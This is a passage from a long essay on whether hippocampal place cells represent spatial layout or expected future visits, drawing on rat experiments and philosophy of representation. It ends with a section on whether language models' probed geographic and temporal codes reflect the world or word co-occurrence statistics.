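Sound alone did not explain the firing. When the same tones played without the task, only 1.7% of CA1 cells responded, compared with 31.1% of the same cells during the task. In another pair of rats, 20.2% of cells responded when each passive tone ended with a reward. These differences are hard to explain with a map of pitch or an SR whose states are tones, because the order of the tones was the same in all three conditions.

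O'Keefe and Krupic object that the rats heard the tones in only one place, so the cells may have been responding to a tone in that particular place. They compare the experiment with one by Itskov and colleagues, who played four sounds to rats on two platforms and trained them to turn left for two sounds and right for the others. Of the cells that responded, 87% did so for only one of the four combinations of platform and turn. This is good evidence that location controls whether a hippocampal cell responds to a sound. But location does not explain why a cell in the joystick task fired at one pitch and not another, because in the later version of the task the rat kept its nose in a port while the pitch rose. *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* raises the possibility that pitch is itself implicitly spatial, because higher tones are associated with higher positions. People are known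 to make this association, but it would need testing in rats.

The best-known result in humans comes from Constantinescu and colleagues (2016), who used a "space" of cartoon birds. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes the design, in which one dimension was the length of the bird's neck and the other the length of its legs. A bird that changed shape moved through the space in a direction set by the ratio of the two changes. Volunteers learned which birds went with which Christmas symbols, and in the scanner they watched a bird begin to change and imagined it continuing. Their brain activity varied with the direction of change in a sixfold pattern, as it should if cells with triangular lattices were involved. The pattern appeared in regions much like those active during navigation.

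The sixfold signal is indirect evidence because, as *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* points out, a scanner does not measure the firing of neurons. Aronov and colleagues did record single cells in the joystick task, but the grid cells typically had no more than three fields, too few to show whether they formed a slice through a lattice. The lattice may also depend on how evenly an animal or person samples a space. In *A multilevel account of hippocampal function in spatial and concept learning*, a single simulated learning mechanism produces a grid-like pattern when an agent explores a square box but not when it learns concepts whose examples come in clumps. If that is right, a grid isn't necessary for a map or special to physical space.

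### Order without a layout

In the bird task, the stimuli had measurable distances between them. Schapiro and colleagues removed these distances by showing people a stream of abstract images. A hidden network determined which images could follow each other, with clusters of images that mostly led to one another. Stachenfeld and colleagues report that activity patterns in the hippocampus were more alike for images in the same cluster, and that the SR reproduces this because images in a cluster have similar successors. They also cite Garvert and colleagues, who found that a successor-based measure best explained how hippocampal responses varied between items in another relational task.

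These studies are strong evidence that the human hippocampus can represent what follows what when there is no spatial layout to map. They matter less for the dispute about rats, because O'Keefe and Krupic exclude the human hippocampus from their argument. They think language extends its spatial framework to other subjects.

Stachenfeld and colleagues simulate a third study, which separated spatial distance from travel time. People moved around a virtual city in which they could teleport between some locations, while only long, winding routes joined others. The hippocampus's responses to two objects became more alike if the objects' locations were close in space or in travel time, and each effect remained after the researchers controlled for the other. Stachenfeld and colleagues treat this as support for the SR, in which a teleporter makes two distant places predict each other. But a separate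 spatial map would also produce an effect of distance that travel time did not explain.

### States instead of places

Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022), in *Space is a latent sequence*, argue that the hippocampus learns sequences and appears spatial only as a by-product. An animal cannot tell where it is from its senses alone, because many places look alike. In their model, each sensation has several hidden states, called clones, and learning assigns different clones to the same sensation when it occurs in different sequences. In a building with two identical landings, one clone would come to represent the landing reached after the front door, and another the landing reached after the kitchen. The model learns which clone follows which after each action. In Carvalho and colleagues' terms, this makes it a predictive model like T, not a stored table of expected visits like M.

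A clone in this model responds to the sensations that led up to the present moment, whereas the SR represents expected future states. Raju and colleagues list the stable place fields behind locked doors among the results the model explains. This is plausible because locking a door leaves most of the sequences inside a box unchanged.

They call the idea that such a cell responds to a location "purely an interpretive convenience for the experimenter", because the animal cannot work out a place field from its own neurons. But they also write that the clones "come to represent variables like locations and heading". These statements conflict unless an animal must be able to draw its map to have one. The rat cannot work out a cell's sequence history either. A better argument for their view would be a case in which location and sequence predict different firing, and the cells fire as the sequence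 predicts.

*Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (Sun, Winnubst and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. Eleven mice ran along a virtual corridor with two reward zones. Early in each trial, one of two wall patterns showed whether the near or the far zone would give water, and the rest of the corridor looked the same on both kinds of trial. The researchers followed about 4,000 CA1 cells per mouse for weeks. At first, many cells fired in all the plain grey stretches. With training, activity in the different grey stretches became distinct, and then activity at the same point began to differ between the two kinds of trial. This difference appeared first just before the far reward zone and later just before the near one.

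Neither the position in the corridor nor the view can explain that last change. An SR whose states are positions cannot explain it well either, because the mouse ran to the end of the same corridor every time. The cells fired differently in situations that called for different behaviour, and Sun and colleagues call them state cells. At the end of the corridor, activity on the two kinds of trial stayed similar in most mice. The mouse's past differed between the two kinds of trial, but its prospects were the same, since it could not know what the next trial would bring. This suggests that the cells' activity reflects the past only while the past is relevant to what comes next. The SR could describe these results if its states were "here, on a near trial" and "here, on a far trial", but it would need another process to discover those states. The clone model addresses that part of the problem.

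Of the models Sun and colleagues compared, only the clone model consistently separated the situations in the same order as the mice. Several standard networks, including transformers, predicted the next view very accurately without developing separate codes. As with grid cells, accurate prediction does not determine the form of the code.

### One mechanism, several maps

If all these findings pointed to a single non-spatial target, the best candidate would be the order of events. Aronov and colleagues propose that place and grid codes may be one product of a general mechanism for encoding sequences of relevant events. The relational theory of Howard Eichenbaum and Neal Cohen similarly treats places as one of many kinds of item that the hippocampus connects. But "relevant" is vague enough to fit almost any result. When Duvelle and colleagues changed which box a rat could reach next, the change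 was relevant enough to alter the rat's behaviour, yet its place fields did not move.

The joystick data fit better with a general-purpose code that has no fixed subject. How strongly a CA1 cell took part in the sound task was almost unrelated to how much its firing depended on location in the foraging box (r² = 0.005). Some features of the circuit carried over, however. Grid cells with wider fields in the box also had longer fields in the sound task, 1.36 seconds compared with 0.78 seconds for those with narrower fields. Such a code would resemble a spreadsheet program, whose columns behave the same way whether they hold rainfall or prices. The program has no subject of its own, although a particular spreadsheet usually does.

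This is compatible with the cells mapping different things in different tasks. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* describes remapping as a switch between coordinate systems for different domains, so the same rat's cells would map space during foraging and pitch during the joystick task. On that view, non-spatial tasks weaken one argument for the spatial account, that these cells must map space because they handle nothing else. They do not show that the cells map something other than space when the rat walks around a room.

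The original ambiguity also arises within each task. The pitch in the joystick task only rose, so the tones closest to the current one were also the tones the rat would hear next. An experimenter could separate pitch from order by making the tone jump between distant pitches in a fixed sequence, then testing whether cells with neighbouring fields respond to tones that are close in pitch or close in the sequence.

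## What would make one domain the target rather than another?

When a rat crosses an open room, its place cells match both the layout of the floor and the visits the rat can expect to make. Philosophers have proposed several facts that could make one of these the map's target, such as the job the map does, how the match contributes to the rat's success, or which mistakes the rat can notice. A secretly locked door is a good test of these proposals because it changes the expected visits without changing the layout. On balance, the proposals support space as the target of the place fields in CA1, but they support it less clearly for other things the same cells do. Some philosophers deny that there is a target to find.

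### Why resemblance cannot choose

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines the match between a map and a domain as follows. Let V be a relation between neurons, such as tending to set each other off, and let H be a relation between things in the world, such as being close together. V and H correspond if some function f assigns a thing to each neuron so that, for every pair of neurons a and b,

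V(a, b) holds exactly when H(f(a), f(b)) holds.

This is very easy to satisfy. If we randomly pair each macaque in a troop with its own neuron, and count neuron a as related to neuron b whenever a's monkey outranks b's, the neurons match the troop's hierarchy perfectly. This is true even if the neurons belong to a rat that has never encountered a monkey. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London match the mountains and rivers of India in the same way.

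A sensible restriction is to count only relations that the brain responds to and that matter to the animal. That rules out the macaques, but both candidates here still qualify. With all four doors open, ranking the boxes by distance from box 1 gives the same order as ranking them by expected visits. If a map only has to get the order right, cells that match the layout will also match the expected visits.

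Where the domains differ, we could say that the map is of the one it fits better, but then maps could hardly ever be wrong, as the map of Turin with the demolished bridge illustrated. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, in *Similarity-Based Cognition*, give the example of a map of Sydney that also fits New York, perhaps to a different degree, and mention two common ways of ruling out New York. The first says that a map is of whatever its users use it to deal with. The second appeals to the past uses that led the agent to keep the map.

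### What a silent lock makes false

Suppose a rat has learned the four-box maze with every door open, and someone then locks the door between boxes 1 and 2 without leaving any sign of it. The rat's place cells keep firing as before. Whether they now misrepresent anything depends on the target:

| Target | The truth after the lock | Is the old map wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the boxes | Box 2 is next to box 1 | No |
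| Path length | Box 2 is three doors from box 1 | Yes, it has them one door apart |
| Expected visits (g = 0.5) | A rat in box 1 can expect 0.04 visits to box 2 | Yes, it has 0.33 |

Path length is a spatial quantity, so a spatial map can also be wrong about a locked door. The clearest contrast is between the layout of the environment and the expected number of future visits to each place.

"Expected" is ambiguous. It could mean what will happen on average, given how the maze really is, or what the rat has reason to expect from its experience so far. Before its first failed push, the rat has no evidence of the lock, so 0.33 is a reasonable expectation. On the second meaning, the map becomes wrong only if the rat meets the locked door and doesn't learn from it. A predictive theorist who wants the map to be about the maze, not just the rat's evidence, needs the first meaning.

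Oddly, the first meaning implies that a rat can make its own map false without anything in the maze changing, because expected visits depend on the rat's habits as well as on the doors. This would happen if the rat got into the habit of going clockwise while all the doors were open. On either spatial reading, the map would still be correct.

### The job of the map

Robert Cummins argued in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) that a representation's target depends on the function of the mechanism that uses it, while its content depends on its structure. A chess program may have a component whose job is to represent the current position on the board. The current position is the target of any arrangement of pieces the component produces, and the program has made an error if the arrangement doesn't match that position.

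By this standard, the unchanged firing in the locked maze is correct if the place cells' function is to represent the layout, but mistaken if it is to forecast visits. Stable place fields therefore don't prove that the target is spatial, since a forecasting system that keeps failing could also produce them. But that failure would be strange, because Duvelle and colleagues' rats had learned about the locks.

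The harder problem is finding out what the job is. An example from Cummins, which Shea describes in detail, shows how little we may learn about the job from the mechanism alone. A toy car drives along a winding track without sensing it. As the car moves, its rear axle pulls a card through the car, and a pin running in a slot in the card steers the front wheels. If the bends in the slot match the bends in the track, the car reaches the end without hitting the sides.

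You could call the card a plan of the track or a list of the turns the car is about to make. Shea finds both elements in it. The pin's position along the card corresponds to the car's location, while its sideways position is an instruction to steer. If someone puts a closed gate across the track, the plan is still correct, but the list is wrong about every turn beyond the gate. The card and the pin are the same under both descriptions, so we would have to ask the designer which one they intended.

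Rats have no designer, so natural selection and learning have to set the target instead. Both depend on results, so if a good map of the floor and a good forecast lead a rat to food equally often, both processes will favour them equally. Cummins's proposal explains error clearly once we know the function, but the dispute over place cells is in large part about what their function is.

### Which match makes the difference

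In a 2017 paper, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski proposed that the match between a map and its target must help to cause the user's success. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, explains this in terms of interventions. Improving the match should make the user more likely to succeed, and spoiling it should make success less likely. Gładziejewski's earlier analysis also requires that the user can detect the map's errors and that the map can guide action when its target isn't currently affecting it, as when someone in Buenos Aires plans a trip round Tokyo.

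To identify a target this way, an experimenter has to spoil the match with one domain while preserving the match with the other, which silently locking a door does. The firing still matches the layout, but it matches expected visits less well, and a rat heading for box 2 pushes on the locked door in vain. Both readings can explain this mistake. It seems to favour the predictive reading because the rat's performance worsened along with the match to expected visits, but a rat with a perfect plan of the boxes would make the same mistake if it also assumed that the door opened. On the spatial reading, the error is in that assumption and not in the map.

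The rat's behavior after the first failure is more informative. If the rat relies on a match between its place fields and expected visits, it should keep making the mistake until the fields change. In Duvelle and colleagues' experiment, the rats pushed the locked doors less while their fields stayed the same, so a better match did not cause the improvement. This is evidence against the predictive reading of the fields. The evidence would be stronger if the experimenters had interfered with the cells directly, because the rats may hardly have needed their place cells to learn which doors were locked.

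Shea counts a correspondence as exploitable if later processing is systematically sensitive to the relation between the neurons, and if the relation in the world matters to the system's tasks. These tasks are, roughly, outcomes that the system can reach from many starting points and that selection, learning or the system's own survival has reinforced. The correspondence fixes what the neurons represent if it explains how the system achieves those outcomes, and if that explanation is "unmediated", meaning the correspondence doesn't just accompany another one that actually explains them.

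The rat in Shea's example has found food at one spot and can return there from many directions. When it pauses, its place cells fire in sequences that run along possible routes, and Shea supposes that the rat takes the route with the shortest sequence. This works because cells that quickly activate each other have place fields close together. Shea concludes that "co-activation of place cells represents spatial proximity of locations". Differences in brightness could not be the target even if they matched the firing better, because brightness would help the rat find food only where it correlated with location.

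Expected visits are a more serious rival than brightness. Whether they directly explain the rat's success depends on how the rest of the brain uses the place cells' firing. If a later stage compares sequences and picks the shortest, route length explains the success, and expected visits help only because they correlate with length. If a later stage instead multiplies each cell's firing by the reward at its place and adds up the results, expected visits explain the success, and closeness helps only because rats soon reach nearby places. On Shea's account, the target therefore depends partly on what happens downstream of the place cells, which experimenters can investigate.

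As a rough test, Shea also suggests asking which correspondence would most affect success if it became more or less accurate. Suppose there is food in box 2 and the rat is in box 1, with the door between them locked. A more accurate plan of the layout won't help, because the rat will still try the locked door. An accurate map of path lengths will send it round through boxes 4 and 3, and so will an accurate table of expected visits. For a rat that pushes doors at random, the expected number of visits to box 2 is 0.11 from box 4 and 0.04 from box 1, so it is better to leave for box 4. The test doesn't separate path length from prediction, but it does show that the rat needs more than a plan of the boxes, though the extra information could be outside CA1.

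A change of habit can distinguish a map of path length from a table of expected visits. Suppose six boxes form a ring, with every door open, and a rat goes clockwise nine times out of ten. Food appears two doors away anticlockwise, which is four doors away clockwise. A rat that follows path length takes the short way. A rat with an accurate table of expected visits chooses the neighbouring box with the higher expected number of visits to the food's box. With g = 0.5, that number is 0.10 from the clockwise neighbour and 0.08 from the anticlockwise one, because the rat's habit takes it towards the food from the first and usually away from it from the second. So the rat goes the long way round. If it instead used a table learned during earlier aimless wandering, it would go the short way, even though the table would be wrong about its current habits.

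Shea's test therefore favours path length over expected visits if the rat's task is to reach food quickly, but either map is good enough if the task is only to get there eventually. Real rats may sometimes make this kind of mistake, since the routes de Cothi and colleagues recorded were most often closest to the SR program's. But on the predictive reading, the rat in the ring goes wrong by following a map that contains no error. That is awkward for Shea's kind of theory, in which accurate representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure.

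### Errors the rat can notice

Miłkowski (2015) argues in *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* that a system represents something only if it can detect its own errors. The governor on a steam engine doesn't meet this condition. When the engine runs too fast, a pair of spinning balls rises and closes the valve, but no part of the device checks an earlier signal and finds that it was wrong. A system can meet the condition by predicting an input and comparing the prediction with what arrives. Detecting errors isn't enough, though. A robot may scan its raw data for accidental changes, but the data don't represent anything unless the robot uses them to refer to or describe something.

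The learning rule for the successor representation seems to fit this account well. Suppose the rat in box 1 expects 0.33 visits to box 2, but pushes the door and finds it locked. One step later it is still in box 1, so under the rule it should have expected only 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.17 visits, and the error of −0.17 lowers its estimate. On the predictive reading, the rat has found a mistake in its map, whereas on the spatial reading the map is still correct because box 2 hasn't moved. On that second reading, the rat's mistaken expectation that the door would open belongs to some state other than the map.

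The map's target need not be the future just because the rat checks the map against the future. People check maps of the present in the same way. A walker who expects a bridge round the next bend and doesn't find one has made a false prediction, and learns from it that the map is wrong about where the bridges are.

An animal can also react to a stuck door without any error in a representation. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto imagine a device that tries one key after another in a lock, moving on whenever a key won't turn. The device responds to mismatches without representing them, and a rat that meets a locked door and turns to the other one may be doing the same. Memory is harder to explain this way. Duvelle and colleagues' rats still tended to avoid the doors once they were open again. No resistance was driving the rats away by then, so some state in them was plausibly wrong about those doors,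 but nothing in the place fields indicated that they were that state.

### Does the rat use the map?

All of these proposals except bare resemblance require the brain to use the map, and for a long time the evidence that it does was indirect. Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded place cells in rats pausing at a junction and found that the cells fired in sequence, first for positions along one arm and then for positions along the other. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto object that this is not yet planning, because some other process would have to evaluate the two sequences and turn the result into a choice, and it was unclear where or how that happened. Johnson and Redish had expressed the same reservation.

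*Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing use. Each day, rats learned which of six sand-filled wells contained food, and 90 minutes later they had to find that well again. In one version, the rats started from different sides of the arena, so they had to remember where the well was in the room. In the other, they started from the same side throughout a session and could remember which way to run. When curtains hid the landmarks in the room, the first group's performance fell to chance, while the second group did as well as before.

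The researchers recorded from CA1 during the ten seconds before each rat left its start box. Some of the active cells had fields at the wells, up to a metre and a half away. In rats that relied on the room, most of these cells had a field at just one well, but in the other rats they often had fields at two or more. Cells for the correct well were more active before correct choices than before mistakes. In a second experiment, the researchers silenced CA1 with light before the rats set off. This caused errors when the task depended on the room but not when it depended on a learned direction.

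Because both groups searched the same arena for the same kind of reward, the errors are unlikely to come from a general loss of motivation or coordination. This answers part of Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's doubt, since it suggests that activity in CA1 at the moment of choice affects where the rat goes, even if nobody has yet found the process that evaluates the options. But silencing removes the firing, so it cannot show that the match between the firing and the room is what helps. To test Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's proposal, an experimenter would have to scramble the order in which the cells fire without changing the amount of firing.

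The rats needed CA1 when they had to remember a place but not when they could remember a movement, as O'Keefe and Nadel's theory predicts. A successor representation could also solve the task, since its table has a row for every start box and the rat would only have to update which well has the food. But that row would cover all six wells in proportion to the rat's usual visits, and the food changed wells from day to day. Extra activity for the day's correct well therefore looks more like recalling a place or simulating a trip than reading a row from the table.

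An animal that navigates well may not be following a hippocampal map. The Transmitter's *Brain computes spatial location outside hippocampus* (2026) reports a preprint in which some mice born without a hippocampus or most of the neocortex could still learn and remember their way through a complex maze. It is unclear whether ordinary mice rely on the same circuits. A brain that develops without a hippocampus may use its other regions in unusual ways, so this finding is compatible with what Gobbo and colleagues found in normal rats. According to a second preprint, ordinary mice carry spatial information throughout the brain. Finding such information in CA1 is therefore weaker evidence that the animal uses it there, and a rat could register a locked door in many other brain regions.

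*Pharmacological Manipulations and Engram Tagging in the Context of Schema Memory*, a conference poster on mice in a large maze, concludes that the hippocampus is essential for forming long-term memories that build on earlier knowledge, but is not strictly required for navigation. If that is right, an explanation of the map's function under a theory like Cummins's should start from memory. The map's function might be to record where things happened, which is closer to the spatial reading than to the predictive one.

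### Is there a target at all?

The philosopher Frances Egan holds that a computational theory explains a system by the mathematical function it computes. On her view, a description such as "represents distance" is a gloss that researchers add for their own purposes. The successor representation fits this view because researchers can use essentially the same matrix to count a rat's visits or rank web pages. For Egan, whether the silent lock made the map false depends on which gloss we choose.

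Even if Egan is right, much of the dispute about place cells would remain. The spatial and predictive accounts assign different functions to CA1, and neuroscientists could still find out which one it computes. Where the two functions agree, however, there would be nothing more to discover.

William Bechtel used place cells to argue that representation is not a mere gloss on a finished mechanism. In *Investigating neural representations* (2016), he pointed out that neuroscientists use claims about what cells represent to guide their research long before they know the full mechanism. The locked-door experiment fits his description, since the two accounts of what place cells map led to different predictions. But a gloss can also guide research. Shea replies more convincingly that a purely neural description leaves out why a pattern of activity leads to this behaviour in this environment. To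 explain how a rat got to the food, we have to mention where the food was and how the firing related to that location.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that a similarity between neural activity and the world can help explain behaviour, but they deny that it makes the activity true or false of anything. Someone who uses the tides to work out the moon's position may get it wrong, but the tide itself is not mistaken about the moon. This is a good objection to anyone who derives content from resemblance alone. Shea adds conditions on use and success to meet it, and against these Segundo-Ortin and Hutto raise an old problem about frogs. Evolution can explain why a frog snaps at small dark things, but it doesn't seem to determine whether the frog's visual system represents dots, flies or food.

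Shea answers that evolution does exclude dots, because the smallness and darkness of prey never helped to feed a frog. The choice between flies and flying food may stay open, but Shea thinks a system this simple need not settle it. Even if this answer fails, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto themselves allow that neural structures can come to resemble "specific aspects of relevant targets", so we can still ask whether resemblance to the layout or to expected visits gets the rat to its food.

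Facchin argues that nobody has observed a structural representation in a brain. The analysis he uses requires each part of a map to correspond to just one part of the target, but neurons respond to too many things. Place cells also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events. If one cell stands for both a corner and a smell, its relation to a neighbouring cell has no single meaning. Facchin grants that a map can survive a few such faults, such as a single dot for both Rome and Paris, but he thinks they are the norm in the brain.

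Facchin's objection is less damaging for place cells than for the other neural maps he discusses. If O'Keefe and Krupic are right that place cells' responses to stimuli such as smells depend on location, a cell may respond to a smell in only one corner, and its activity still identifies that corner. Facchin also largely sets aside activity that arises inside the brain without an outside stimulus because, he argues, nobody has a reliable way to connect it to a target. That leaves out the sequences that place cells produce during pauses, on which Shea bases his verdict. Facchin's objection is stronger against the idea that every cell stands for a single place. For example, place cells tended to have more fields in the rats that Gobbo and colleagues trained to run in a learned direction.

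It is also uncertain which relation between the cells makes up the map. Cells with overlapping fields fire together while the rat runs, and cells also fire one after another while it rests. Stachenfeld and colleagues' theory is about average firing rates, while Shea's verdict is about which cells trigger each other. One relation can change without the other, as happened for the cells with stable fields in Widloski and Foster's arena. Asking what "the" hippocampal map represents assumes that these neurons carry only one map.

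### Four possible verdicts

The first possibility is that the target is space. This is the most plausible answer for CA1 place fields, because they stayed the same after the rats learned about the locks. The target would then be the layout, with closed doors counting as walls, rather than the length of the open routes. Some vagueness would remain, because, as Shea notes, the cells might stand for absolute positions or for positions relative to landmarks or to one another, and there may be nothing in so simple a system that decides between these.

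The second possibility is that the target is expected visits. To support this for CA1, researchers would need to find a later stage that uses the firing as a forecast, for instance by weighting it by reward. They would also need to show that disrupting the forecast while leaving the layout intact makes the rat choose badly. The shifting reward cells that Yaghoubi and colleagues recorded do not provide this evidence, because they seem to anticipate reward rather than visits.

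A third possibility is that the hippocampus has both kinds of map, in different circuits or in different uses of the same cells. Place fields could map the floor while the timing of firing during pauses maps the open routes. The subiculum could also build a long-range forecast from CA1's output, as Bennett and colleagues proposed in 2024. Shea argues that the contents of interacting parts have to make sense together. This is a reason to assign CA1 and the subiculum different targets, since a forecast that starts from the rat's location needs something to supply that location.

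The last possibility is that no fact settles which domain is the target. This is most likely for a rat raised in open boxes that has never met a barrier or formed a regular route. A map of the layout and a map of expected visits would have led it to the same choices, so its learning would have favored neither. The history of the species might still favor one, since wild rats live among burrows and obstacles, where the nearest spot in a straight line can be a long way round. If it doesn't, locking a door could not reveal what this rat's map had been a map of. It would be the rat's first experience in which the difference mattered, and what the rat learned from it might give the map its first definite target.

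## Do language models map the world or the statistics of text?

Researchers can read a city's latitude and longitude from the internal activity of a language model trained only on text. This result raises the same problem as place cells do, because places that are close together also tend to appear in similar passages. Counts of which words occur near each other are enough to produce much of this geography. That shows where the map came from, but the philosophers who have examined the case disagree about whether it also settles what the map represents.

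### Coordinates in the activity

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and transforms the vectors in a series of layers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Llama-2 models and trained linear probes on the resulting vectors. A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The probes could estimate the coordinates of places that were not in the probes' training data, and similar probes could estimate when historical figures had died.

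*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. R² is the share of the variation that a probe accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world, and concluded that their results supported the second answer.

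Earlier studies had suggested that superficial statistics might be enough. In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from word statistics. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that three language models predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec, a much simpler method. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that this study used small models and only a few hundred cities, but they did not try Word2Vec on their own data.

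Barenholtz tested static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector summarising the words that tend to occur near it. The vector for a name is the average of its words' vectors, and no network processes the name. On Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places, R² for predicting location was between 0.50 and 0.59. These scores were low partly because the words in a name don't always identify the place. When Barenholtz used vectors that belonged to particular Wikipedia articles, R² rose to 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2 on the same places.

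Of the words behind these scores, British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were closer to the vectors for places further east, while the names of American universities and cities were closer to those for places further west. A probe can therefore estimate a place's longitude partly from regional spelling.

Llama-2 was still more precise. Half its estimates were within about 760 km of the right place, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors. Barenholtz found that most of its advantage over averaged word vectors came from getting the country right. A rule that gave every place the average coordinates of its country would score 0.96 or higher. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's estimates and the true latitudes was only 0.35, though that was higher than the 0.06 for one set of averaged word vectors. Barenholtz suggests that richer word associations might account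 for this advantage too. But the lack of detail is not itself evidence against a map of the world, since such a map can be too coarse to show which of two nearby towns is further north.

### Why word counts produce waves

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why a table of word counts contains a map, using the kind of mathematics that produced the repeating patterns in the successor representation (SR).

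Their starting point is a table of how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. Let P(i,j) be the probability that a pair of nearby words, picked at random from the text, consists of words i and j, and let P(i) be the overall frequency of word i. If the words have nothing to do with each other, P(i,j) equals P(i)P(j). The table's entries are

C(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]

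An entry in the table is 0 if two words appear near each other as often as chance predicts, 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and −0.67 if they do so half as often. Karkada and colleagues computed the table for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, counting two words as near each other if they were at most 16 words apart.

Methods such as Word2Vec choose a vector for each word so that multiplying two words' vectors number by number and adding up the results gives a value close to their entry in C. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that the resulting vectors are approximately the strongest eigenvectors of C, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. Finding the eigenvectors is therefore enough to predict the arrangement of the months or the American states.

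This is easy if C(i,j) depends only on the distance between i and j, in time or space. January and March would then have the same entry as June and August. Karkada and colleagues assumed this and found that it describes the real counts for months and years well.

As a small example with invented numbers, suppose C is 0.9 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.3 for opposite ones. Since these entries depend only on distance round a ring of four, the eigenvectors are the same as in the four-box maze with all its doors open. The pattern 1, 1, 1, 1 has an eigenvalue of 2.2, but it has the same value for every season, so it can't distinguish them. The patterns 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, −1 both have an eigenvalue of 0.6. After scaling, they put winter at (0.55, 0), spring at (0, 0.55), summer at (−0.55, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.55). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order,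 although the table contains no dates.

For the 12 months, the patterns are waves with one cycle a year, two cycles a year and so on. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the months form a circle when plotted on the two strongest patterns. Years form a line instead of a ring, so their waves trace an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The curve for the Wikipedia vectors had kinks at the two world wars, which they attribute to the large number of articles about those years. Since those years were as long as any others, the curve here follows what people wrote about.

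The evidence for geography is weaker. For the 48 contiguous American states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence falls off with the distance between the states' centres. This predicts patterns that vary slowly across the country, and the patterns in word vectors and in Gemma look similar. But they judged the similarity by eye, and chose the two numbers in their formula the same way. They also left out the strongest pattern in Gemma's activity, the largest difference between the states, because it separated names made of two tokens, such as West Virginia and New York, from the rest.

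### Reading a position from waves

A linear probe can recover a position from these waves because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For a position x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π)[sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

The probe only has to learn the weight of each wave. The first wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, the first three give 0.83 and the first ten give 0.94. A probe can therefore score well on longitude even if no single part of the network represents longitude.

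In another test, Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. The estimates for every kind of vector, including Llama-2's, were worse than guessing the average. This shows that these probes don't extrapolate, but it leaves open whether the vectors contain a map, because a perfectly regular map made of waves could fail the same test. The same formula shows how. A probe trained only on places near x = 0 can do very well with one wave, because sin(πx)/π is almost exactly x there. At x = 1, that probe gives 0 instead of 1.

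### Text as a walk

If each word is treated as a state and a text as a walk from word to word, the table C resembles the SR quite closely. The SR adds up discounted future visits, and Karkada and colleagues' count adds up the occurrences of a word near another one, with a weight of 16 for the adjacent word, 15 for the next and so on down to 1. The count includes words both before and after, so C is symmetric, like the SR of a rat with no preferred direction. C also adjusts for how common each word is, which the SR doesn't do for places.

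In both cases, a learner that is given no distances develops a code that looks spatial. Karkada and colleagues point out that the firing of grid cells also resembles a sum of a few waves, and they propose that a network learning to predict an animal's next position would form such patterns spontaneously. This is plausible for an animal that wanders evenly through an open room, but a purely spatial table would produce the same waves.

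A rat has to cross the floor between two places, so the layout directly constrains the order of its experiences, whereas a text can mention Hawaii right after Maine. The layout of the country affects the text only because people have reasons to mention neighbouring places together, such as a shared border or the same storm. People also mention places together for reasons unrelated to geography, as in an alphabetical list of states, which puts Alabama beside Alaska.

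### Erasing the months' co-occurrences

If the circle of months were just a record of how often each month appears near each of the others, erasing those counts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the co-occurrence table, setting P(i,j) to P(i)P(j) for every pair of months so that C was zero for those pairs. Their abstract describes removing all the sentences in which two months co-occur, but the edit they made is milder, because deleting the sentences would also have removed the months' links to the other words in them.

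With vectors of 1,000 numbers per word, the months still lay on a ring in the right order (leaving out "May", which has other meanings). The products of the months' vectors also came very close to the original values of the entries the researchers had erased.

With 25,000 numbers per word, the vectors could have reproduced the table exactly, including the zeros, but with 1,000 they can keep only its broad patterns. The months' place in those patterns depends on many other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse holds for "beach". In a further test, the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

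Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its frequency rises and falls around that peak:

P(i at time t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here g is a curve that is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over t gives

P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

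where K is the average product of two copies of g, one shifted by the time between the two peaks. Suppose g is a cosine wave that makes each word 80% more frequent at its peak and 80% less frequent six months later. Two words with the same peak then occur together 32% more often than chance. Words whose peaks are three months apart occur together exactly as often as chance, and words six months apart 32% less often. Co-occurrence depends only on the time between the peaks, so what was an assumption about the months now follows from the hidden variable.

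This also explains why the circle is hard to destroy. If 1,000 words are seasonal, only 12 of them are months, so erasing the links among the months removes about 1% of the entries that determine each month's position.

### What the hidden variable is

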